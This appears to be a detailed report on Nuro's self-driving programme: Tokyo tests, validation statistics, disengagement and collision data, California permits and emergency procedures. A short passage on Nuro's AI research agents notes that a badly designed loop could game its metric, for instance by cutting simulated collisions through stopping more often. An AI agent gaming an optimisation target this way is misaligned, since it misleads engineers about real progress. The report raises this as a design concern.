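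According to Sriram, Nuro first tested the system on a closed course in Las Vegas, in large-scale simulation and in "shadow mode", where the software makes decisions but does not control the car. On public roads in Tokyo, Nuro used only a "handful" of vehicles, with the safety drivers that Japanese law requires, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA- and Uber-backed Nuro is testing autonomous vehicles in Tokyo*.

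Nuro's claim of "no Japanese training data" also does not rule out other ways of adapting the system to Japan. Engineers could learn from mistakes in shadow mode and change a setting or a rule without retraining the model. They could also mirror American recordings to create left-hand traffic, although this would reverse the writing on signs. Nuro has not said that it did either.

There also seems to be a conflict with Nuro's earlier plans. Eleven months before the test, Wessling (2025) reported in *Nuro brings autonomous vehicle test fleet to Japan for data collection* that Nuro would send cars to Japan within weeks to gather data for its AI model. Nuro may have postponed the trip, or it may have collected the data but kept it out of training to use for testing. Keeping it out would be good scientific practice, but it would mean Nuro had Japanese data to check its system against before the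 cars drove themselves there.

The larger problem is that Nuro's announcement, as Sriram reported it, included no figures for how often the safety operators took over. With an operator aboard, a car can drive around Tokyo whether it needs help every five miles or every 5,000. The scale was also small. If five cars each drove 50 miles a day for 60 days, they would cover 15,000 miles. Even with no necessary takeovers, that would show with 95% confidence only that the system needs fewer than one per 5,000 miles, which is far from enough to justify removing the operator.

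Nuro's Tokyo test is fair evidence that the company can start testing in a foreign city without rebuilding its software, which would save time and money. It gives little indication of how soon the operator could leave the car. TechRepublic's *Nuro Tests Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicles in Tokyo* (2026) similarly called it "an early proof point, not a verdict". A better test of the general model would compare takeovers per mile during the first weeks in Tokyo and in a new American city, using the same software version.

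Waymo has taken a slower approach in Tokyo. In *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, the president of Nihon Kotsu, Waymo's taxi partner, said Nihon Kotsu drivers had spent the past year helping Waymo's system adapt to the city's roads. Nuro plans to add Japanese data to its model over time, so it also seems to consider zero-shot driving insufficient for a commercial service.

The test also had a commercial purpose. In *US Self-Driving Startup Nuro Begins Testing on Tokyo Streets* (2026), Andrew Chapin told Bloomberg Law that Japanese carmakers were "very interesting potential customers". These carmakers export to many countries, and they would struggle to sell cars with a driving system that needed months of tuning in each country.

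### Hearing sirens

Ambulances also sound different in Tokyo, where they use a two-tone siren instead of the rising and falling wail common in the United States. A model trained only on American sirens may not recognise Tokyo's. In November 2025, Nuro introduced its "Unified Siren Perception Model" in *Building Better Ears*.

A driverless car has to hear sirens because a building or a line of trucks may hide an ambulance from its cameras and lidar. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) explained in *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* that the car also needs the emergency vehicle's position to decide what to do. The Gravity should pull over if an ambulance is coming up from behind, but wait before the crosswalk if the ambulance is about to cross the intersection ahead.

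Sun and colleagues used two inexpensive microphones. Two microphones can give a direction because sound reaches the nearer one first. If a pair of microphones is 1.5 metres apart and a siren is 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead, the sound travels an extra 1.5 × sin 30°, or 0.75 metres, to the left one. At 343 metres per second, that takes about 2.2 milliseconds.

However, a siren 30 degrees to the right of straight behind produces the same delay. The car cannot tell the two apart from this measurement alone, and it needs to respond to them differently. A third microphone set further forward or back would distinguish them, and a camera that picks up flashing lights might too. Echoes can also mislead the car, because the loudest sound may be a reflection off a building. Nuro's use of "unified" suggests that one network handles several of these tasks, perhaps detecting a siren and finding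 its direction.

### AI agents that improve the driving model

Improvements and errors matter more when one model has to serve many vehicles and cities. Nuro described using AI agents for part of this research in *Nuro Autoresearch* (Zhou, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), published on 30 July, and in *Nuro Autoresearch in Practice*, published a week later.

A Nuro job advertisement describes the method. An agent reads a model's current state and test scores, forms a hypothesis about what might improve the model, and launches an experiment. It then evaluates the result and either proposes the change or drops the idea. Nuro runs this loop on the training pipelines for its driving model. The agents work in isolated environments with limited permissions because they could otherwise damage production software.

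The difficult part is telling a real improvement from luck, because training the same network twice gives slightly different scores. The size of this variation is called the "noise floor". If scores vary with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and an agent tries 200 changes that do nothing, the best of them will typically appear to improve the score by about 1.4 points. An agent can face this problem within a weekend, while a human researcher who tries five ideas a month rarely faces it on such a scale. The usual remedy is to retest the best change on new scenes, where a lucky result tends to disappear.

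In another job advertisement, Nuro warns that a badly designed loop "optimizes hard against a metric that means nothing". It asks for statistical standards for accepting a change and for tests that resist gaming. The job also includes fine-tuning open vision-language models on Nuro's driving data, using both labelled examples and reinforcement learning.

Neither advertisement gives the number of changes agents have found or how much those changes improved driving. An agent that works only to reduce simulated collisions could succeed by making the car stop more often, a trade-off that also appeared in Nuro's CIMRL tests. The agents need to score collisions, blocked traffic and discomfort together, and people at Nuro still have to decide how much of one to accept for less of another.

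## 2026: Road tests, validation and the safety record

The Gravity began driving itself on public roads in December 2025, with a safety operator in the driver's seat, according to a May 2026 release from Nuro. Before that, people had driven the cars manually. Kothari says the road tests began in January, but Nuro is the better source for its own start date.

By May, Nuro was testing nearly 100 Gravitys in several cities and states. Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, reported that they ran around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston. Herger (2026), in *Lucid-Nuro-Uber Engineering Vehicles in Mountain View*, posted footage of the cars on 9 October. The footage independently confirms that the cars were on the road, but it doesn't show how often their operators had to take over.

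The first passengers were selected Uber employees, who could order a Gravity in the Uber app and rode with an operator still aboard. Nuro's *A Milestone Toward Robotaxi Deployment* (2026) announced the rides on 13 April. According to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*, one aim was to test pickups and drop-offs, which are among the hardest parts of the job and don't arise when a test car drives without passengers. The car has to find a legal place to stop near a person who may be standing at a bus stop or on the wrong side of the street, and a passenger may open a door in front of a cyclist.

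Employees are likely to be sympathetic riders, and Uber chose which ones could ride. Neither company appears to have published the number of rides or takeovers. The rides are therefore good evidence that the app, the car and the driving system work together, but weak evidence of safety.

### What simulation, the track and the road can each show

Tilo Schwarz of Nuro described the company's tests to Dickmann as a matrix. One axis is where Nuro tests, which can be in simulation, on a closed track or on a real road. The other is what it tests, which can be the complete system in a real car, a virtual car, or a simplified setup for one part of the system.

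| Place | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Can repeat rare and dangerous events thousands of times | Simulated sensor data and people may differ from real ones |
| Closed track | Uses real sensors, brakes and tyres | Allows few runs, and only of situations that engineers think of |
| Public roads | Shows how often situations occur and how real people react | May not produce a particular rare event in a year of driving |

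Simulation is especially useful after a software change, because engineers can run the same scenes on the old and new versions. But Schwarz said simulation and AI-generated scenes "cannot be the whole argument by themselves".

Nuro's track in Las Vegas opened in 2021. Nuro (2025) explained that it checks new behaviours there before trying them in traffic. The company can rearrange the traffic lights and intersections to match places where its cars have had difficulty. Staff use obstacles, moving platforms and other road users to stage events such as a pedestrian stepping out of a hidden spot at night, or a traffic signal losing power. Faisal reported that Nuro ran driverless tests on this track, including some with pedestrians and right-of-way violations, before it removed the operators in November.

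A test track cannot produce enough runs to prove that failures are very rare. If the Gravity stopped for the hidden pedestrian 300 times in a row, Nuro could be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 such encounters. That would be useful during development, but one failure in 100 encounters would be far too many for a large fleet.

Nuro also uses fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose to see how the system responds. In simulation, engineers can make a sensor drop out, disturb the timing of its data or push a setting to an extreme. On the track, they can cause a real fault in a sensor or the vehicle.

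How the car should respond to a fault depends on when it happens. Losing the front camera before a left turn is a reason to wait, but losing it halfway across the oncoming lanes may be a reason to keep going. If a turn lasts five seconds and engineers want to try 20 faults at every tenth of a second, they need 1,000 runs. At ten runs an hour, that would take 100 hours on a track, so most of them are better done in simulation. Engineers still have to do some in a real car, because a failing part can have side effects that the simulator doesn't include.

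On its safety page, Nuro describes how these tests lead to a launch. The company sets commercial, safety, legal and policy goals, and its engineers turn them into measurable requirements. They test individual modules, then the complete system's behaviour in the intended ODD, then the vehicles on public roads. Nuro mentions "dozens of validation categories" but gives no pass marks, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are. Nuro also says its approach "draws from" ISO 26262 and UL 4600, a standard for safety cases. This is a much weaker claim than certification by an outside body.

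### How Nuro looks for gaps in its tests

A car can pass every test and still be dangerous if the tests leave out an important situation. Buermann, de Gelder and Op den Camp point out in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* that such a gap can arise because the original recordings don't cover the ODD or because the developer chooses scenes from them poorly.

Nuro starts by dividing the ODD into classes of manoeuvre and context, such as turning, merging or yielding. Schwarz said that this list should be complete, so road tests should bring only new instances of known classes. This standard is useful because any scene that fits no class shows that the list is incomplete. But a fleet of 100 cars could go a long time without encountering a missing class that a larger fleet would find quickly.

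The Good-Turing estimate shows how large the difference is. It estimates the chance that the next scene is of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of scenes. Suppose Nuro has 90,000 scenes and has seen nine types only once. The chance is then 1 in 10,000. If each car records five notable scenes a day, 100 cars would encounter a new type about every 20 days, and 10,000 cars would encounter about five a day.

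*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nuro and Stanford University, presents a way to sort driving recordings into classes automatically. Its classes come from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary people's driving and catalogued the conflicts in which a crash became more likely. The experiment used 68 types of conflict and 90,000 scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, from self-driving cars.

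The method has three steps:

1. A mostly automatic tool, designed by experts, labelled 10,000 scenes. The paper treats these labels as correct.
2. The team used 8,000 of those scenes to train a vision-language model and kept the other 2,000 for testing. The trained model then labelled the remaining 80,000 scenes.
3. A much smaller network, SCOUT, learned to reproduce those labels from features that the car's perception system had already calculated.

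SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds to label a scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the larger model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. On one graphics card, it could label all 90,000 scenes in about eight days. The larger model would need 72 days, and one person would need roughly nine years of full-time work.

SCOUT is faster than the larger model but somewhat less accurate. It averaged 0.80, against 0.84 for the larger model, on a score from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses. SCOUT did worst on turning conflicts, scoring 0.75. It missed 28% of them, and 21% of those it reported were false alarms.

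Wrong reports are probably a bigger problem than missed scenes for finding gaps, because they can make an empty class look covered. A missed scene makes Nuro underestimate its evidence and do some unnecessary testing. SCOUT may also share the driving system's blind spots, since it works from the same perception features. If those features contain no trace of a motorcycle behind a van, SCOUT cannot label the scene as a motorcycle conflict. Nuro would need to check a sample of scenes by some other means, such as having people watch the video.

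When Nuro finds a gap in its scenario coverage, it can create synthetic scenes to fill it. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows one such scene, which software generated from a written description. A Nuro job advertisement for the coverage programme also mentions synthetic reconstructions of accidents. These are useful because real crashes reveal combinations of events that an engineer might not think to write down.

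### A left turn at night in the rain

An unprotected left turn, one without a green arrow, shows how the steps could fit together. The Gravity's ODD includes darkness and light rain. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose Nuro has recorded 5,000 unprotected left turns. Of these, 20% were at night, 5% were in light rain, 20% had oncoming traffic at 40 to 45 mph, 10% had a vehicle blocking the view, and 10% had a pedestrian at the crosswalk. If these conditions are independent, all five occur together in 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 of left turns, or 1 in 50,000. The 5,000 recordings would then have about a 90% chance of containing no such turn. Collecting 30 examples on the road would take about 1.5 million left turns.

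Nuro would, however, have recordings of about 50 left turns at night in light rain. Engineers could add a van, a pedestrian and a hidden motorcycle to each one. With five motorcycle speeds, six moments for the pedestrian to step out and five gaps in the traffic, each recording would give 150 variations, or 7,500 in all.

Next they need a rule for what counts as a pass. Avoiding a collision is not enough, because the Gravity could do that by forcing an oncoming driver to brake hard. In the earlier example, braking hard from 45 mph took 34 metres. It would take about 50 if a wet road cut the deceleration from 6 metres per second squared to 4. A gap that is acceptable in dry weather may therefore be too short in the rain, even if the Gravity crosses at the same speed.

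If the car failed 12 of the 7,500 runs, engineers would look for what the failures had in common, perhaps headlights reflecting off the wet road, and recreate some of them in Las Vegas with real sensors. They would also compare simulated and real camera images, since a simulator that leaves out water on the lens makes the test too easy.

Finally, they can estimate how often the system would fail on the road. A failure rate of 12 in 7,500, in a situation that arises once in 50,000 left turns, gives one failure in about 31 million left turns. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis, each making 50 left turns a day, would make about 180 million a year and fail about six times, and some of those failures would be crashes.

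This estimate depends heavily on the frequencies. If vans block the view ten times as often at the intersections where Uber's customers travel, the fleet would fail about 60 times a year. Nuro therefore needs ordinary road miles even for events it tests in simulation, because only road driving can measure how often each condition occurs.

### What the mileage claims cover

Nuro claims over 1.7 million autonomous miles with "zero at-fault incidents" on its product page and over two million on its company page. It gives no date for either total.

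Nuro does not break down either total by vehicle, speed, or whether a safety operator was aboard. The company has tested delivery robots, Priuses and the Gravity, and it still uses more than one of them, since its Texas emergency manual covers both the Gravity and the Prius. A mile in a delivery robot at 25 mph on a quiet street is much easier than a mile in a Gravity at 45 mph.

The Gravity's share of the two million miles may be small. If 100 cars each drove themselves 50 miles a day, they would cover 1.8 million miles in a year, almost as much as Nuro's total. Either the cars have driven much less than that, or Nuro wrote the page before most of the Gravity tests. The second explanation is plausible because the page lists nine vehicle platforms, while Nuro has elsewhere counted ten.

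Safety operators also make a record of zero at-fault incidents much easier to achieve, because their job includes preventing them. In Nuro's 2025 California tests, the vehicles switched to manual driving about once every 646 miles. At that rate, there would be about 3,100 switches in two million miles. If one in 100 prevented a crash, operators would have prevented about 31 crashes, and the record would still show zero at-fault incidents. Engineers can estimate how many crashes operators prevented by replaying each switch in simulation with the software left in control. Nuro does not appear to have published such an estimate.

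### Disengagements

California requires companies to report their disengagements, the switches from automated to manual driving during tests. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* compares the results:

| Company and reporting year | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
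| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

A February 2026 release from the California DMV gives the end of the reporting year as 30 November 2025. The Gravity did not begin driving itself until December, so the figures describe Nuro's older vehicles. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, called the figures a poor sign for the Uber robotaxi, but they are relevant to it only to the extent that it uses the same software.

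Consumer Watchdog also wrongly concluded in its headline that Nuro "could not go" 700 miles without human intervention. The 646 miles is an average, so if disengagements happen at random, about a third of 700-mile stretches would have none. The group was campaigning against an Uber ballot measure on legal liability, which gave it a reason to present the figures harshly.

Still, Nuro's decline is too large to be chance. At the 2024 rate, it would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, but it had 244. Nuro may have tested newer software, chosen harder routes or told its operators to take over sooner. Newer software and harder routes would be normal for a company developing a new system, and earlier takeovers could make the tests safer. Nuro does not appear to have explained the change publicly, so a real decline in performance is also possible.

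Comparisons between companies are less reliable. The Robot Report noted that each company decides what counts as a disengagement, and the DMV cautions that it did not design the reports for comparison. Zoox's figure is three times as good as Waymo's, although Waymo has far more driverless experience. The reports also exclude testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, so they do not cover Nuro's work in Houston and Las Vegas.

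The first report to include the Gravity should cover December 2025 to November 2026. If the DMV keeps to its recent schedule, it will publish that report in early 2027, close to the planned start of public rides. But the DMV was revising its reporting rules in 2026, so the data may come in a different form.

### Collisions and fault

Companies testing in California must also report, within ten days, any collision that causes property damage, injury or death. As of 9 January 2026, the California DMV's list had nine reports from Nuro, dated from July 2023 to September 2025. All of these collisions happened before the Gravity began driving itself. The list has no Nuro report from December 2025, but one month is too short to say much about the new car.

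Seven of the nine collisions fall within the two reporting years in the table above, when Nuro drove about 368,000 miles. That is about 19 collisions per million miles, or one every 53,000 miles. The rate is rough because the seven may include collisions in manual mode, and many may have been minor. With so few collisions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8 to 39 per million miles.

So Nuro has had collisions, and "zero at-fault incidents" must mean that the other party caused them or that a person was driving the Nuro vehicle. If other drivers caused all nine, that would count in Nuro's favour. If each side were equally likely to cause a collision, the chance of Nuro causing none of the nine would be 1 in 512. But Nuro does not say who decides fault or by what standard.

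Fault is also a poor measure of how well a system drives. If the Gravity brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind hits it, the driver behind may be at fault for following too closely, so a robotaxi could have such a crash every week and keep a perfect at-fault record. A good driver also avoids crashes that other people would have caused, which an at-fault count doesn't measure. In one scene in the *SCOUT* paper, a motorcycle runs a red light in front of a Nuro test car and both stop in time, but Nuro's at-fault total would still be zero if they had collided.

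The federal regulator, NHTSA, collects crash reports whether or not the automated vehicle was at fault. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one from February 2026, in which a Waymo and an SUV collided in San Francisco after the Waymo had stopped for a red light. The report lists damage but no injuries, and gives the vehicle model and whether the driving system was engaged. With the same details on Nuro's crashes, outsiders could separate the Gravity's from the Prius's and check Nuro's claim case by case.

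### What zero in two million miles can prove

Even if Nuro's claim is accurate, the true rate could be above zero, because a driver who has never crashed may not have driven far enough to crash. A record of zero can still be used to calculate a statistical upper limit on the rate.

Suppose at-fault incidents happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of having none in m miles is then e^(−λm). To find the 95% upper limit, set that chance to 5%:

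e^(−λm) = 0.05, so λm = ln 20 ≈ 3

With m = 2 million miles, λ is 3 ÷ 2 million, or 1.5 incidents per million miles. A higher rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time. For the earlier claim of 1.7 million miles, the limit is about 1.8 per million miles.

At one incident every 667,000 miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one about every 55 years. Nuro's record is therefore consistent with that of a very good driver, but also with that of an ordinary driver who causes one crash in a lifetime.

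Deaths are much rarer, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. The American average is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a company would need 3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100 million), or about 250 million miles without a death. Nuro's total is less than 1% of that. At 60,000 miles a year each, 100 test cars would take about 42 years to cover the distance and 10,000 robotaxis would take five months, so a company can only gather this evidence after a large launch.

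The test is also hard to pass. A system twice as safe as the average would still be expected to have 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of having none. A company that did have a death would need more miles to show the same thing, even if its system was safer.

Both calculations rely on assumptions that Nuro's record does not fully meet:

- **The system stays the same.** Nuro keeps changing its software, and the cars in the driverless tests also have newer hardware.
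- **The miles resemble the future service.** Nuro's total includes an unknown share of delivery robots, and an operator was watching during the Gravity's first year.
- **Incidents are independent.** A faulty update could cause the same mistake in many cars on the same day, and one crash can kill several people.
- **The human average is a fair comparison.** It includes highways, drunk drivers and old cars, while the driverless Gravity keeps to streets with limits of 45 mph or less.

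The changes to the system matter most. Most updates don't change most of the system's behaviour, so the mileage count needn't restart from zero after each one, but counting every mile since the first delivery robots as evidence for the Gravity is too generous. If only 200,000 of the two million miles were similar enough to count, the upper limit would rise from 1.5 to 15 at-fault incidents per million miles.

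### Waymo's evidence and Nuro's reply

Waymo reports a serious-injury crash rate less than a tenth of the human rate, based on over 200 million driverless miles. If human drivers had one such crash every five million miles, a round number for illustration, they would have 40 over that distance, and a tenth of that is four. Chance could not explain so large a difference. Over only two million miles, however, human drivers would average 0.4 such crashes, so an ordinary driver would have a 67% chance of matching Nuro's record of zero.

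Waymo's evidence is not fully independent either, because Waymo supplies the mileage and makes the comparison with human drivers itself. But Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and outsiders can count many of those crashes themselves from state and federal reports. Nuro publishes only a total and its own judgment about fault.

Consumer Watchdog quoted a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety. Nuro does not appear to have answered the group directly. Its closest reply is Schwarz's description of validation as "a portfolio of methods, not a single magic lever". He said routine lane changes are common enough to test with recorded miles, but near-crashes need simulation, reconstructed scenes and carefully chosen data. Nuro also tests its modules separately,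 for example by measuring how well the perception module detects particular objects at a given distance in the rain.

Schwarz is right that mileage cannot be the only proof. No company, including Waymo, could have started if regulators had required 250 million miles before the first public ride. A thousand simulated versions of a dangerous left turn are also more informative about that turn than a million miles of easy driving.

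But the argument helps Nuro only if the other methods produced good results, and Nuro has published few of those results. The *SCOUT* paper measures how accurately a tool labels scenes, not how well the car drives through them. Nuro could report the share of situation classes in which the Gravity has met its targets, or how many operator takeovers prevented a crash, without revealing how its software works.

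## 2026: Permits, driverless testing and the delayed launch

Nuro can decide when a car is ready to drive with nobody inside on its own track in Las Vegas, but it needs permission from two state agencies on California's public roads. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a self-driving car may use the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers.

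*Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposed ruling, explains that a company needs a DMV permit before it applies to the CPUC as a "charter-party carrier", a legal category for businesses that carry people in hired vehicles. Each agency has its own series of steps from testing to commercial service.

| Permit | Agency | What it allows | Does Nuro have it for the Gravity? (early December 2026) |
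|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety operator | DMV | Tests on any public road in the state | Yes |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests with no safety operator, within set limits | Yes, since spring 2026 |
| Deployment | DMV | A service for the public | None announced |
| Drivered pilot | CPUC | Free rides with a safety operator | Yes, since 7 May 2026 |
| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Free rides without a safety operator | None announced |
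| Drivered deployment | CPUC | Paid rides with a safety operator | None announced |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Paid rides without a safety operator | None announced |

Nuro needs the DMV's deployment permit and the CPUC's driverless deployment permit to sell driverless rides. Electrek reported in May that Nuro had applied for neither. The deployment permit that Nuro received years ago was for delivery vehicles.

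Uber does not appear to hold any of the seven permits in its own name. It is missing from the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, which lists companies that may test with a safety operator, and from the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, but both lists predate Nuro's 2026 permits.

The DMV approved new deployment rules on 28 April. Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters that manufacturers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety operator and another 50,000 without one before they apply. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that manufacturers must also submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations.

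Meeting the mileage requirement proves little about safety. By the same calculation as for Nuro's two million miles, driving 50,000 miles without an incident would rule out only rates above one incident every 16,700 miles. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case, which may include test results that Nuro has not published.

### What Nuro received in spring 2026

Nuro had held a driverless testing permit for six years, but it covered a low-speed delivery vehicle, according to TechCrunch's *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch*. The DMV confirmed in May that it had added the Gravity to that permit, so Nuro did not need a new one. Nuro dates the change to April, while Faisal dates it to May.

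In November 2026, Faisal counted six companies that could test without a safety operator. By comparison, 30 companies had DMV permits to test with one in March 2025.

On 7 May the CPUC let Nuro join its drivered pilot programme. Under the CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2026), which lasts until May 2029, Nuro cannot charge for rides, and each car that carries passengers needs an operator with a DMV test permit. The cars also cannot serve an airport unless the airport authority agrees.

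Uber employees had already been riding in the Gravity for more than three weeks by then. A likely explanation is that state law defines a charter-party carrier as a business that carries people "for compensation", so free rides for a partner's staff may not count. Neither Nuro nor the CPUC appears to have explained this publicly.

The same question affects the next stage, in which employees will ride with nobody in the driver's seat. If free staff rides fall outside the CPUC's rules, those rides can begin under the DMV permit alone. Otherwise, Nuro first needs the CPUC's driverless pilot permit, because its current CPUC permit does not cover driverless passenger rides.

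Nuro also had to ask the CPUC for an exemption because its Gravitys use manufacturer plates. Charter-party carriers must give the CPUC a list of their vehicles with a commercial registration for each, and only Nuro's Priuses have one. In Nuro's *Request for Exemption From the Commercial Registration Requirement* (2026), dated 22 April, James Owens declared under penalty of perjury that Nuro would operate both models in the same way, with the same insurance, maintenance standards and supervision by a safety operator. He wrote that only the type of registration would differ.

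The CPUC granted the exemption with the permit, for up to 12 months. Under the existing rules, staff can renew the exemption once, for another 12 months. Even with the exemption, the test Gravitys cannot become paid taxis on their current manufacturer plates, because those are only for limited testing and demonstration, and full deployment requires commercial registration. That limit fits Uber's plan to use separate cars for public rides.

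### Who would hold the permit for a paid service?

The division of work between Nuro and Uber creates a harder problem. According to Baker, a carrier can list only vehicles it owns or leases. Nuro is the carrier in the pilot and owns the test cars, but Uber or its fleet partners will own the cars in the public service.

Nuro could lease the cars from their owners and remain the carrier. Uber or a fleet partner could apply instead, but the CPUC's process is designed for applicants that hold the DMV permit themselves. The CPUC could also grant another exemption. It has already let carriers use vehicles that belong to a parent company, but Uber is only an investor in Nuro.

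The CPUC knows that its rules in this area need work. The rulemaking it opened in August 2025 includes partnerships between self-driving companies and other passenger carriers among its subjects (CPUC, 2025). Baker's proposed ruling of September 2026 covers exemptions, airports and a few other matters, but not these partnerships. It has no legal force unless the commissioners approve it, and they could vote on 8 October at the earliest.

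Nuro faces this extra paperwork because it licenses its system instead of operating a fleet. Waymo runs its own service in California and avoids most of the difficulty. The companies can probably solve the problem with a lease, but they do not appear to have announced which of them will be the carrier.

### Where the Gravity may drive

The DMV permit sets the limits on driverless tests in California, and InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* reported which counties and weather conditions it covers. The Texas limits come from Nuro's April 2026 first-responder plan.

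| | California, driverless | Texas, driverless | Texas, with a safety operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Santa Clara and San Mateo counties | Houston area | Houston area |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 45 mph | 70 mph |
| Roads | Limited by the top speed | Surface streets with limits up to 45 mph | Includes highways with limits up to 70 mph |
| Time | Day or night | Day or night | Day or night |
| Weather | Includes light rain and fog | Light rain, light to moderate fog | Light rain, light to moderate fog |

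The Texas column for driverless cars describes what Nuro designed the Gravity to do. The Houston tests still had safety operators in November.

Nuro sets the same weather limits with or without an operator. If heavy rain starts in Houston, an operator can switch to manual driving and take the car back to the depot, but a driverless Gravity has to stop and wait. A sudden storm could stop a whole fleet at once, so whoever runs the service would need to watch the forecast and bring cars in early.

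The speed limit keeps the car off the freeways that connect the Bay Area's cities. A 20-mile trip that takes 20 minutes at a steady 60 mph would take 48 minutes on surface streets at an average of 25 mph. The first service would therefore suit short local trips much better than a ride to San Francisco.

San Francisco is also outside the two permitted counties. A headline in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026) placed the November tests in San Francisco, but all four test cities are in Santa Clara County, roughly 30 to 40 miles to the south. Nuro can't test without an operator in San Francisco until the DMV extends the permit.

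### A police stop, step by step

Suppose a driverless Gravity in Houston rolls through a stop sign and a police officer decides to pull it over. Nuro's plan sets out what should happen:

1. The officer turns on the patrol car's lights and siren. The Gravity detects them and comes to a safe stop.
2. The car disables its motors, locks its brakes so that it cannot roll, and turns on its hazard lights to show that it is no longer driving itself.
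3. The officer approaches from either side but avoids standing in front of the car or behind it. Proof of insurance is in the glove compartment.
4. The officer calls Nuro's emergency hotline and gives the car's ID number, licence plate and location. A remote operations specialist can confirm whether the car is in autonomous mode and send documents electronically.
5. If the officer wants the car moved, the specialist may be able to drive it remotely.
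6. The car starts driving itself again only after the officer tells the specialist that it can.

The last three steps depend on someone answering the phone, and the fifth also needs a good data connection to the car. The Gravity still has a steering wheel, but the plan has no procedure for an officer to drive it by hand. Officers also cannot push the car aside with the brakes locked.

Remote driving is mainly useful at low speed. If video and commands take a total of 0.3 seconds to travel between the car and the specialist, the car moves 0.7 metres at 5 mph, but 6 metres at 45 mph. This delay is acceptable for moving a car to the kerb, but not for driving it through traffic.

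### After a fault or a crash

The Gravity stops by itself after a "significant" fault. Nuro's plan does not define that term or specify whether the car should leave the traffic lane first. First responders then call the same hotline, and Nuro sends an employee to the car and has it towed.

After a crash, the car will not try to drive itself. This rule addresses a danger seen in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

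Staying still can also be dangerous if the car has stopped across a busy road. But its sensors may be damaged, and the software may not detect someone underneath. It is safer to have a person check before the car moves, as long as they can get there quickly.

Firefighters may also have to cut the car's power. Nuro's plan includes extracts from Lucid's emergency guide, which show that the Gravity has two low-voltage batteries "for redundancy". This supports Lucid's claim that the car has backup electrical power, but it also means firefighters have to disconnect or cut the negative cables of both batteries to turn off the low-voltage system. They have to disconnect a separate loop under the hood to isolate the high-voltage battery.

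Rescuers should open the doors and, if possible, move the car before they cut the two low-voltage cables. Once both are cut, the exterior door handles and windows stop working, and nobody can release the electronic parking brake.

The plan has at least two mistakes. It lists engine oil among the fluids that may leak from the Gravity, which has no engine. It also says the electrolyte in the Gravity's lithium-ion battery is potassium hydroxide, which is typical of nickel-metal hydride batteries like the one in Nuro's Prius. Lithium-ion batteries normally use flammable organic solvents. The advice to cool the battery with plenty of water is still sound, but Nuro should correct the plan because fire crews may read it at the scene.

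### What Nuro has not disclosed about remote staff

Nuro's plan does not give the number of cars per remote assistant, how often the cars request help, how quickly staff answer, or how long an employee takes to reach a stopped car. It is also unclear whether the same people monitor the cars and answer the hotline.

These numbers affect both cost and safety. If 100 cars each need three minutes of help every two hours, that is 50 requests and 150 minutes of work an hour. This would keep two and a half people busy, so three might seem enough.

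But requests do not arrive evenly. If they come at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula shows that with three people on duty, about 70% of the cars would have to wait. The average wait across all requests would be about four minutes, during which a stopped car could block a lane. With five people, 13% would wait, and the average would fall to about nine seconds.

Even five people could fall behind if many cars needed help at once. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights and 50 cars each needed three minutes of help, five people would need half an hour. A company can reduce this risk by training the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without requesting help, or by keeping extra staff on call.

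A new California law, SB 1246, allows local penalties from 2028 when a self-driving vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Fines can reach $10,000, and companies will have to provide stronger operator support. The law will not yet apply when Nuro's service is due to start, but a company planning for thousands of cars has good reason to prepare for it now.

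### Driverless tests and the new launch date

Nuro had permission to test the Gravity without an operator more than six months before the partners announced that the tests had begun. When TechCrunch reported on the permit in May, Nuro was not ready to start. Its spokesperson told Electrek only that driverless testing would begin later in the year.

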